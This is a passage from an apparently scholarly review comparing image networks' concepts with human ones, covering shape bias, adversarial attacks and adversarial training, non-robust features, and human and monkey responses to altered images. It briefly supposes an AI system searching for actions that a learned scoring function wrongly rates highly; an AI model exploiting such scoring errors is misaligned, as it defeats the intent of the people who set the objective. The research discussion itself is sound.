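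Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry, by texture. Human agreement was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. The benchmark scores each cue separately by where the right answer falls in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/*r*

Here *r* is the rank of the right answer, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Unlike shape bias, this measure falls when a network fails to recognise a cue.

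On the original images, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 77 per cent. On the new ones, texture made up 49 per cent of its combined sensitivity to texture and shape. Robust networks, which had seemed to favour shape strongly, showed no significant shift in preference. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were better at using both cues.

The new benchmark, however, presents each cue in its purest form, using different categories for shape and texture, so it measures how well a network can use each cue rather than which one prevails when they conflict. A ResNet-50 could use both equally well and still classify the cat in elephant skin as an elephant.

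### Do people and networks mean the same thing by texture?

Style transfer relies on a network's own description of texture. For each pair of features *i* and *j* in a layer, it computes

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *F*ᵢₘ*F*ⱼₘ

where *F*ᵢₘ is the strength of feature *i* at position *m*. The sum runs over all positions, so *G* records which features occur together but not where. Two images with the same *G* have the same texture as far as the network is concerned, and the experiment assumes that people would agree.

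The networks' grouping of textures matches people's only in part. De Paolis and colleagues computed *G* for 5,640 pictures of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, bumpy and woven. They then clustered the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of their *G* values and measured how much information a picture's group gave about its human class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best layer of any of the 12 convolutional networks gave about 2.7 bits, roughly half.

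The clustering program may have missed some structure in the networks' descriptions, and a picture can be both striped and woven, so the true overlap could be larger. Geirhos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which textures generated from a network's features looked very similar to real ones. A network can therefore contain enough information to reproduce a texture that looks right to people and still group textures differently than people do.

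This mismatch may have made the original experiment easier for networks than for people, because the borrowed textures matched a network's statistics rather than human categories. This description of texture originally used the network VGG-19, and the similar VGG-16 had the lowest shape bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested. With only four networks, that could be a coincidence.

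### Shape bias and human concepts

The shape-bias test measures only whether shape or texture determined the label given to an image. A program that compared outlines with 16 stored silhouettes could have a shape bias close to 100 per cent without containing any other information about objects such as cats.

A network can have a low shape bias and still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear decoders on the activity of networks that favoured texture. A decoder trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6 per cent, where guessing would give about 6 per cent. Less shape information remained in the later layers that produce the label. The network had represented the object's shape but made little use of it in choosing a label.

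Shape is not always the right cue. A wheat field seen from above has no characteristic outline, and people recognise it by its surface. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. To use categories as people do, a network must rely on the cue that suits each category rather than on shape for all of them.

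Cue-conflict images also cannot reveal every wrong cue. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. An ordinary network recognised 77 per cent of waterbirds over water but only 13 per cent of those over land. Passing its activity through part of a language model raised the figure for waterbirds over land to only 20 per cent. A network could follow shape in every cue-conflict image and still depend on the background, as the wolf classifier depended on snow.

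High shape bias is some evidence that a network has human-like categories. If the network also recognises most of the images, it relies on shape, as people do, to name those 16 kinds of object when shape and texture conflict. This rules out the possibility that it gets the names right only by using texture, but small, deliberate changes to the pixels can still fool it.

Networks can predict ImageNet's labels fairly well from either local patches or shapes, and the same ResNet-50 architecture learned to favour one or the other depending on how researchers altered its training images. This fits Maxwell's weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which several sets of abstractions would work.

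## What do adversarial examples show about a network's concepts?

An adversarial example is an ordinary-looking picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, while people see no relevant change. Unlike a cat in elephant skin, which people can reasonably label in different ways, it isn't ambiguous to them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014). Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and what they show about a network's concepts depends on which explanation is right.

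### How an attack works

Let *x* be a picture's pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, *c*\* its correct category, and *p*(*c* | *x*) the probability that the network gives to category *c*. An attacker looks for a change *δ* that meets two conditions:

argmax *p*(*c* | *x* + *δ*) ≠ *c*\* and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The first condition requires the network's top answer to be wrong, and the second keeps the change small. For small colour pictures, researchers usually let each pixel value change by at most *ε* = 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range from dark to bright.

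Attackers find *δ* with the same calculation that trains the network, but they adjust the pixels instead of the weights. They calculate how the error would change if each pixel changed, then adjust the pixels to increase the error. In the standard attack, projected gradient descent, they take many small steps and, after each one, trim any change that exceeds the limit.

A picture made to fool one network often fools others, even ones that have a different architecture and were trained on different photographs. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this is hard to explain if adversarial examples are just random flaws, because separately written programs rarely contain the same bug.

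### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the average error *L*(*x*, *y*) over pictures *x* with labels *y*. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error an attacker could cause within the limit:

average of max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

In practice, the training program repeatedly attacks its own network and trains it to give the right answer for the altered pictures.

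Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after any allowed change. Testers can't try every change, so they run several strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

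In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 networks from this ranking. The most robust network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. It classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary network. The 30 networks for ImageNet averaged 46.7 per cent robust accuracy, although the attacks on them could change each pixel by only half as much. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs averaged 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

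These scores bear on a disagreement from 2018 that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to retain "weird squiggles", special inputs that break the category people intended, and doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough data and a large enough network. Neither prediction has clearly been borne out. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen to three quarters since then, but that test uses tiny pictures from ten categories and covers only one kind of change.

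### Real features or bugs?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Suppose there are two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and let *f*(*x*) measure some feature of a picture *x*, such as how furry it is, centred so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) is still positive when an attacker chooses, for each picture, the tiny change *δ* that makes this product smallest. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in natural photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn to use both robust and non-robust features.

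The researchers tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", which would look wrong to a person. They altered and relabelled the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

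In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they gave all the images in a category the same new label, so that every dog was labeled a cat. The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong label, and a network that learned from them would do worse than guessing on the test.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
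| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new network had therefore learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which no person would see a cat.

This could also explain why attacks transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered pictures with fixed labels. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often attacks made for the original network also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

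*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) objected that the attacks might have added faint traces of visible features. A simple classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label version, so some of that version's success came from such traces. After training on the fixed-label version, it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-label result is the better evidence.

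A second reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes to pictures that would fool one network but not ten others of the same design. These changes fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Standard attacks fooled the newly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with the altered pictures, the network trained on them classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that do.

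Non-robust features may be useful only to networks trained with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used networks trained with labels to make two versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each version by four methods, three of which use no labels during the main training. A network that learned by comparing altered copies of pictures kept 79 per cent of its usual accuracy with robust features, but 43 per cent with non-robust ones. The worst of the four methods kept 31 per cent with non-robust features. Attacks transferred well between networks with different architectures trained by the same method, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

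This result is more informative about the natural abstraction hypothesis than the original one. Wentworth claims that many kinds of mind will find the same summaries, and Li and colleagues' robust features come closer to passing that test than the invisible ones do. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts rather than real features, which goes further than the evidence. A method that learns by filling in missing parts of a picture gains little by encoding a pattern too faint to affect the result, even if the pattern reliably indicates a cat. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the same question in philosophical terms, namely whether such features are artefacts or real aspects of the world that people cannot perceive. If they are real, a network that uses them can recognise cats in a way that people cannot, but if they are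 artefacts, its success on ordinary photographs depends partly on accidents of how it learned and how people made the pictures.

### Everything a network classifies as a cat

Non-robust features describe what a network responds to, but not how far its categories extend. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the full range of images that a network would put in a category. They define the perceptual manifold of a category *c* as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it with high confidence:

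{*x* : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9}

To sample this set, they start with an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn independently between 0 and 1. They repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat", resetting any value that leaves that range, and stop when the confidence passes 90 per cent. They repeat this from up to a million random starting points to get a sample of images that the network confidently classifies as cats.

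They measure the cloud's dimension by its participation ratio, which is higher when the variance is spread more evenly over many directions. This is the same effective dimensionality that Elmoznino and Bonner calculated for a network's layers, but here the directions are combinations of pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the ratio can be at most 3,072.

An ordinary network classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. Its ratio was about 3,060 for each category, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one category. A second measure of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For ImageNet, the network's ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because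 volume generally grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network accepts exponentially more images than people would.

The researchers found the same pattern in CLIP when they adjusted noise until its similarity score with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. The resulting images still looked like noise to people, and their participation ratio exceeded 135,000. As a control, the researchers replaced the phrase with a string of random letters. The resulting ratio was statistically indistinguishable from those for the meaningful phrases.

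The high dimension suggests a simple explanation for adversarial examples. If the "cat" set spreads through nearly all of image space, then any picture of a dog must be close to some image in it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

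(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

where *R* is a kind of average radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks to zero as *d* approaches *D*. The second term covers the distance that remains in the ellipsoid's own directions. In a simulation with *D* = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Two random pictures are 512 apart on the same scale.

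The toy model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the squared distance is only about 3, so the attacker still couldn't reach an ellipsoid 50 away. But in real networks, the measured distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Starting from photographs of other categories instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances.

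Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had sets that were lower-dimensional and further from random pictures. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for the photographs. The samples began to look like the animals in a few categories with the lowest ratios, such as deer (80) and dogs (133) in one network with 71 per cent robust accuracy. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable.

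This correlation does not show that a high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so it should take a larger change to turn noise into a confident "cat". This lower sensitivity could both improve robust accuracy and make the samples less like the noise they started from. A stronger test would be to reduce the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

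### Is this a fair comparison with human concepts?

The comparison is between all the images a network classifies as cats and a collection of photographs, but people also recognise cats in cartoons, woodcuts and noisy television pictures. For a fair comparison, experimenters would need to start from noise, adjust the images step by step and ask people to judge them, as the researchers did with the networks.

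Any set of images defined by a confidence threshold, whether a person's "cat" or a network's, also has full dimension in a strict sense, since a small enough change to any pixel leaves an image inside the set. The participation ratio instead measures how the samples spread, which depends on how the researchers obtained them. A small change is enough to turn noise into a confident "cat" for an ordinary network, so the network's samples keep almost all the variety of the noise, while the human samples are photographs of real animals.

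But adding acceptable noise to the photographs would not close the gap. If their participation ratio were 10, adding random noise with the same total variance as the photographs, spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, would raise it to only about 40. Including cartoons and woodcuts would raise it further, but nothing about how people recognise cats suggests a figure near 3,060.

Another difficulty is that the thresholds exclude many ordinary photographs. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption in CLIP, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms from CLIP's "bedroom" set. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about pictures they classify correctly, so the 90 per cent threshold excludes many of those too. The sets therefore consist largely of images that score higher than photographs of real objects do. Random letters also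 gave CLIP the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension is little evidence about its concept of a bedroom in particular.

A CIFAR-10 network also has to divide its confidence among ten categories, with no option for "none of these", whereas a person shown noise can say that it shows nothing. This may explain why the network assigns noise to a category, but not why it does so with 90 per cent confidence. CLIP behaved similarly without having to divide its score among categories.

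The samples are better evidence than the dimension. They show that a network can sort photographs of cats much as people do and still confidently label as "cat" images that no person would. If a concept is a way of grouping things that extends to new cases, then the network's grouping differs from the human one, at least for cases far from its training pictures. This does not show that the network groups ordinary cats by features alien to people.

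The difference matters most in a search for unusual inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the danger of an AI system that runs a huge search for the action that a learned function scores highest. Even if the function is right about almost every natural case, the search could find an action that it wrongly scores highly, just as a search over images can find noise that a classifier labels a cat.

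### Images that only the network recognises

The search can also start from a real photograph and remove what people recognise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual conditions by requiring the network to keep its correct answer *y* while the picture changed by at least a set amount:

argmax *p*(*c* | *x*′) = *y* and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≥ *ε*

As the required change grew, CIFAR-10 pictures came to look like coloured noise, but ResNet-18, a convolutional network, still classified them correctly with nearly 100 per cent confidence. Five people tried to identify the same images. Their accuracy fell from 85 per cent on the originals to 8 per cent on the most altered versions, for which they chose "cannot tell" 83 per cent of the time. The 83 per cent figure is based on only 12 judgements, but the drop in accuracy is too large to be an accident of the small sample.

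Borji also used other networks as stand-ins for people. On the most altered CIFAR-10 pictures, a second convolutional network was right 48.5 per cent of the time and CLIP 24 per cent. Both did better than the five people, so they are imperfect substitutes. Still, their errors confirm that the images had lost much of what other recognisers use.

The changes destroyed texture faster than outlines. At a moderate level of change, a measure of texture similarity had fallen to zero, while a score for how well edges survived was still 0.45 out of 1. Borji tested whether a network that favours shape would therefore recognise the images better. The test used a small vision transformer, a design that earlier studies had found to favour shape more than convolutional networks do. On pictures altered to suit a convolutional network, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy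 than a second convolutional network did.

Shape bias did not help because the remaining edges no longer identified the object. A network trained only on edges scored 60 per cent on the original pictures and 10.5 per cent on the most altered ones, about the same as guessing. The shape-bias test measures which cue a network follows when it can recognise both, but these images contained little usable shape and had patterns specific to the network under attack. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, a second network correctly classified only about 10 per cent of heavily altered images, and none at the largest change. However, the transformer was small and trained only on CIFAR-10, so a much larger network with a strong shape bias might do better.

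Adversarial training did not help either. A network with a robust accuracy of 45 per cent kept its answer for every altered picture. This is not very surprising, because adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer after a small alteration, not for keeping it after a large one. The result also fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that a network with similar robust accuracy produced only unrecognisable samples. They saw recognisable animals only with more robust networks, and only in some categories. Borji did not test any CIFAR-10 networks as robust as the best of those.

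## Are people and monkeys fooled by the same images?

People who argue that networks learn alien concepts usually assume that images made to fool a network have no effect on people or monkeys. Before 2018, hardly anyone had tested this except by looking at the altered images and seeing nothing wrong with them.

Since then, researchers have capped either the change to each pixel value, as in the attacks described earlier, or the length of the whole change, √(Σ*δ*ᵢ²). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by the full range from dark to bright gives a length of √150,528, or about 388. Dividing a length by 388 gives the typical change per pixel value as a share of that range, which puts all the experiments on roughly the same scale.

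### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered images in ways that fooled ten convolutional networks at once, because an attack that works on many networks is more likely to transfer to another system. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 12.5 per cent of its range (32/255), which is enough for people to notice.

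The 38 participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial change upside down before adding it to the picture, which hardly affected the networks. In 61 of 91 comparisons (one for each person and pair of categories), people were less accurate with the adversarial change than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same data.

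Altering a picture could cause errors just by covering up something important. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also used pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the attack's target category more often than chance, so the changes pushed them towards it. But people with unlimited time generally still named the original object.

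### Guessing the network's answer

An attacker can also fool a network without starting from a photograph, by building an abstract pattern, such as a round golden blob, that the network confidently labels "bagel". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could tell how a network had labelled such patterns and other adversarial images, using eight experiments with 1,800 participants. In most of the experiments, people guessed the network's label, but in one they said what they themselves would call the image.

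When people chose from 48 labels, 88 per cent of them matched the network more often than chance predicts. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that matching it on two of the 48 images was enough to count. By this method, about 45 per cent of people answering blindfolded would have counted too. They recalculated the results as average agreement:

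| Task | Agreement with the network (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static, eight images | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs altered in one corner | 73.5 | 50 |
| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces | 59.6 | 50 |

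People matched the networks' labels more often than they would have by guessing, but often because the wrong answers were easy to rule out. When the alternatives were random labels, average agreement was 49.8 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. It was only 28.5 per cent when Dujmović and colleagues chose alternatives that suited each pattern's visible features. For example, they offered "lighter" and "table lamp" for a pattern with a bright orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano". They also made new images of static for which agreement was no better than chance. In a final experiment, they used patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent.

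Zhou and Firestone doubted that people had recognised most of the images. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick one of its labels. The results therefore show that people can often see some of what a network responded to, but not that people would put the image in the same category.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255 (0.8 to 6.3 per cent of the range), and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" in one and towards "truck" in the other. They asked people to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would choose the same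 one both times, and so on average would do no better than chance.

About 390 people took part in this experiment, and similar numbers in two related ones. In all three, people tended to choose the picture that the networks favoured, even with the smallest changes. But the effect was tiny. At 2/255, people made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network not used to make the images. People also made few errors when asked to name the object in a picture, even at 16/255.

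Image changes influenced people whether they were designed with convolutional networks or with transformers, so the effect does not depend on an architecture that resembles the visual cortex. In a direct comparison, people found the transformers' changes more convincing. Those changes followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever change had the stronger edges. People may therefore have been responding to faint traces of ordinary visible features, like those Goh found in the pictures of Ilyas and colleagues, rather than to patterns that only networks normally use.

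### Neurons in a monkey's IT

A person's choice comes after many stages of processing, so a picture could strongly affect neurons in the visual cortex without changing that choice. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's IT. They fitted a robust network to the sites' responses and used it to design adversarial pictures that should change each site's firing as much as possible. They then showed the monkey these pictures, refitted the network to the new recordings, and repeated the process over six days.

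They measured the sensitivity of a site as

average over pictures *x* of max |*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* + *δ*)| / *σ*

Here *r* is the site's response, *σ* is how much that response normally varies between pictures, and the maximum is over all changes *δ* up to a given length. Units in the last layer before the output of an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. This second difference may be larger than measured, because the researchers could calculate the best attack on a network's unit but had to use an imperfect model to attack a neuron.

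A change of length 2.5, or about 0.6 per cent of each pixel value's range, was typically enough to make a site respond to its least preferred category of picture as strongly as to its favourite. At length 10, the average response reached 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the sites' favourite categories. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like those categories. When 50 people tried to detect changes of length 1, they were right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

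This does not mean the monkey would have mistaken a dog for something else, because many neurons together encode the category. Suppose that 200 neurons contribute equally to telling dogs from cats, and that their average response is one standard deviation higher for dogs. An attack that shifts one neuron's response by three standard deviations shifts the average by only 3/200, or 0.015 standard deviations. To change the category, the attacker would have to shift many neurons' responses in the right direction with a single small change to the picture. A change that does this for one neuron may have no effect on another or shift its response in the wrong direction.

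Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across the population of IT neurons or in a later area. Alternatively, they suggest that primates may be easier to fool than previously thought.

### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects on people by using robust networks to design the changes. Each change could have a length of up to 30, or about 7.7 per cent of the range per pixel value, whereas two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Online, 119 people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, with no noise afterwards, and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

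When image changes were designed only to make a robust network give a wrong answer, people chose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the changes were designed to produce a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, nor did blending in a photograph from the target category. To be equally affected, people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did.

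These changes were large enough to add visible parts of another animal. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work by Florian Tramèr and others showing that an attacker who can make changes with a length above 20 can fool people just by pasting in a small object from the target category. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers, so haste was probably not the main cause.

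The nine-way choice may also overstate what people saw, because a person who sees a vaguely bird-like smudge and has to choose from nine animals will pick "bird". When the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target category 70 per cent of the time, even though the images were often unconvincing for some categories.

### Steering neurons

The same laboratory then tried to control several neurons at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three monkeys, typically at ten IT sites at a time. Overnight, they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to alter new pictures, aiming to shift the sites' activity in a chosen pattern while otherwise changing it as little as possible.

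In one test with seven sites, researchers raised the activity of a single site by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, depending on the site, while the other six typically changed little. This supports the explanation that an image can strongly affect one neuron without fooling the monkey because it can have very little effect on neighbouring neurons. For more complicated patterns, the average shift was 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times the unintended shift. The network predicted larger and more precise effects than the monkeys' neurons showed.

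The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, so the experiment did not test whether the pictures looked different to them. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) offers some evidence that altering activity in high-level visual cortex can change what a monkey perceives. It used a network to choose where to stimulate the cortex electrically, and the stimulation significantly changed two macaques' perceptual choices in a recognition task. However, electrical current affects many neighbouring neurons together, unlike a picture designed to drive only one site.

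Some networks are more useful than others for this kind of control. In the experiment by Prince and colleagues described earlier, the robust version of a network controlled neurons much better than the ordinary version. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite newer work by the same group (2026) as showing that robust networks give stronger control than ordinary ones. According to Wang and colleagues, models that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons, but some of these models could predict which pictures designed with other models would work.

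Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature. Across natural pictures, that feature has a standard deviation of 10, while a fine-grained feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct weights on these features are 1 and 0, but the fitted weights are 1 and 2. The mistake hardly matters on natural pictures, because it adds an error of about 0.2 to a signal of about 10.

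To increase the neuron's response, however, an experimenter changes the picture in the direction of the fitted weights, so the fine feature changes twice as much as the coarse one. For a step of length 1, the model predicts a rise of √5, or about 2.24, but the real rise is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The same model could correctly predict the response if only the coarse feature changed. A similar error may help explain why changes designed with ordinary networks had so little effect on people in the 2023 experiment.

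### What the shared effects could mean

People may use some of the same features as networks but give them much less weight. This fits the small, consistent effects that Veerabadran and colleagues found, which they attribute to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use networks' hidden features to categorise things if they could recognise them. On this reading, people already use them slightly. The features would then not be alien, and translating a network's category into a human one might mostly require changing the weights. But a network in which a faint pattern outweighs a clear picture of an omelette still groups new cases differently from people.

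People may also have their own adversarial examples, which nobody has found because nobody can calculate the best attack on a human brain. Reznik and colleagues credit this suggestion to the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. The sensitivity of IT neurons makes it more plausible, but does not show that such images would change what a person sees. If the suggestion is right, being easy to fool is not enough to show that a network's concepts differ from ours, since human concepts would have the same weakness. But it would not show that networks share our concepts, because people and networks could be fooled by entirely different images.

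Finally, some of the altered pictures may contain good evidence for the new category. If a change adds a crab's claws and shell to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "crab" has not been fooled. The changes were large enough that this plausibly explains much of the 2023 result. That would weaken the claim that people are as vulnerable as networks, but it would also count against the claim that robust networks' concepts are alien, because people recognised the intended animal in changes found using those networks. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people unlimited time to describe the pictures in their own words, without a list of categories.

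## Do robust networks draw the same boundaries as people?

When researchers used robust networks to alter pictures, people often saw the category the researchers intended. This suggests that adversarial training moves a network's categories closer to human ones. But two observers can both see a crab in an altered picture of a dog and still disagree about where the boundary between dogs and crabs lies. That boundary matters because it determines how a system classifies unfamiliar things.

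### Why photographs cannot settle it

Accurate image networks mostly agree with people, and with one another, about new photographs of the kind they learned from. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of how this agreement can hide a difference. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn to separate the two partly by traces the camera leaves in the picture. It might even be more accurate than a network that used only the animal's appearance. Only an unusual picture, such as a phone snapshot of a wolf, might reveal that it relies on these traces.

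A very large number of human judgements does not solve the problem either, as Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found in a simulation. They started from about 4.5 million human judgements, in each of which a person saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. They took 20 networks and fitted a linear transformation to each one's activity so that it predicted these choices. If *S*ᵦ꜀ is the similarity between pictures *b* and *c* after the transformation, the predicted probability that a person picks *a* is

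exp(*S*ᵦ꜀/*T*) / [exp(*S*ₐᵦ/*T*) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀/*T*) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀/*T*)]

The number *T* controls how random the choices are, and Avitan and Golan set it so that the simulated choices varied as much as real people's.

They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which predicted new choices best. With 4.2 million choices for fitting, this test identified the network that had generated the data less than 80 per cent of the time. With 100,000 choices, it did so less than half the time. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. The errors favoured one version of CLIP, which often predicted best even when another network had generated the data.

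Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but also made all the networks worse at predicting people's choices. The simulation covers only behaviour, and Avitan and Golan say the problem could be milder or more severe for brain recordings. Still, the brain scores described earlier also depend on fitted linear mappings, so the network with the best score may not be the one most like the brain. The simulation also included the correct model among the candidates, which a real experiment does not.

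### Images that a network treats as the same

Instead of using photographs, researchers can look for images that a network treats as equivalent and test whether people do too. Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they look identical but contain different wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image in a chosen layer of the network, regardless of how it looks to people.

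To make one, the researchers record the layer's activity *a* for a photograph, say of a bear. They then start from random noise, which produces activity *a*′, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce

‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖

A generated image counts as a metamer of the original only if the network's activity patterns for the two images match far better than those for two random photographs, and if the network gives both images the same label. Each layer receives its input from the one before, so two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer. If the network ignores the same things that people ignore, a metamer of a bear photograph should still look like a bear to people.

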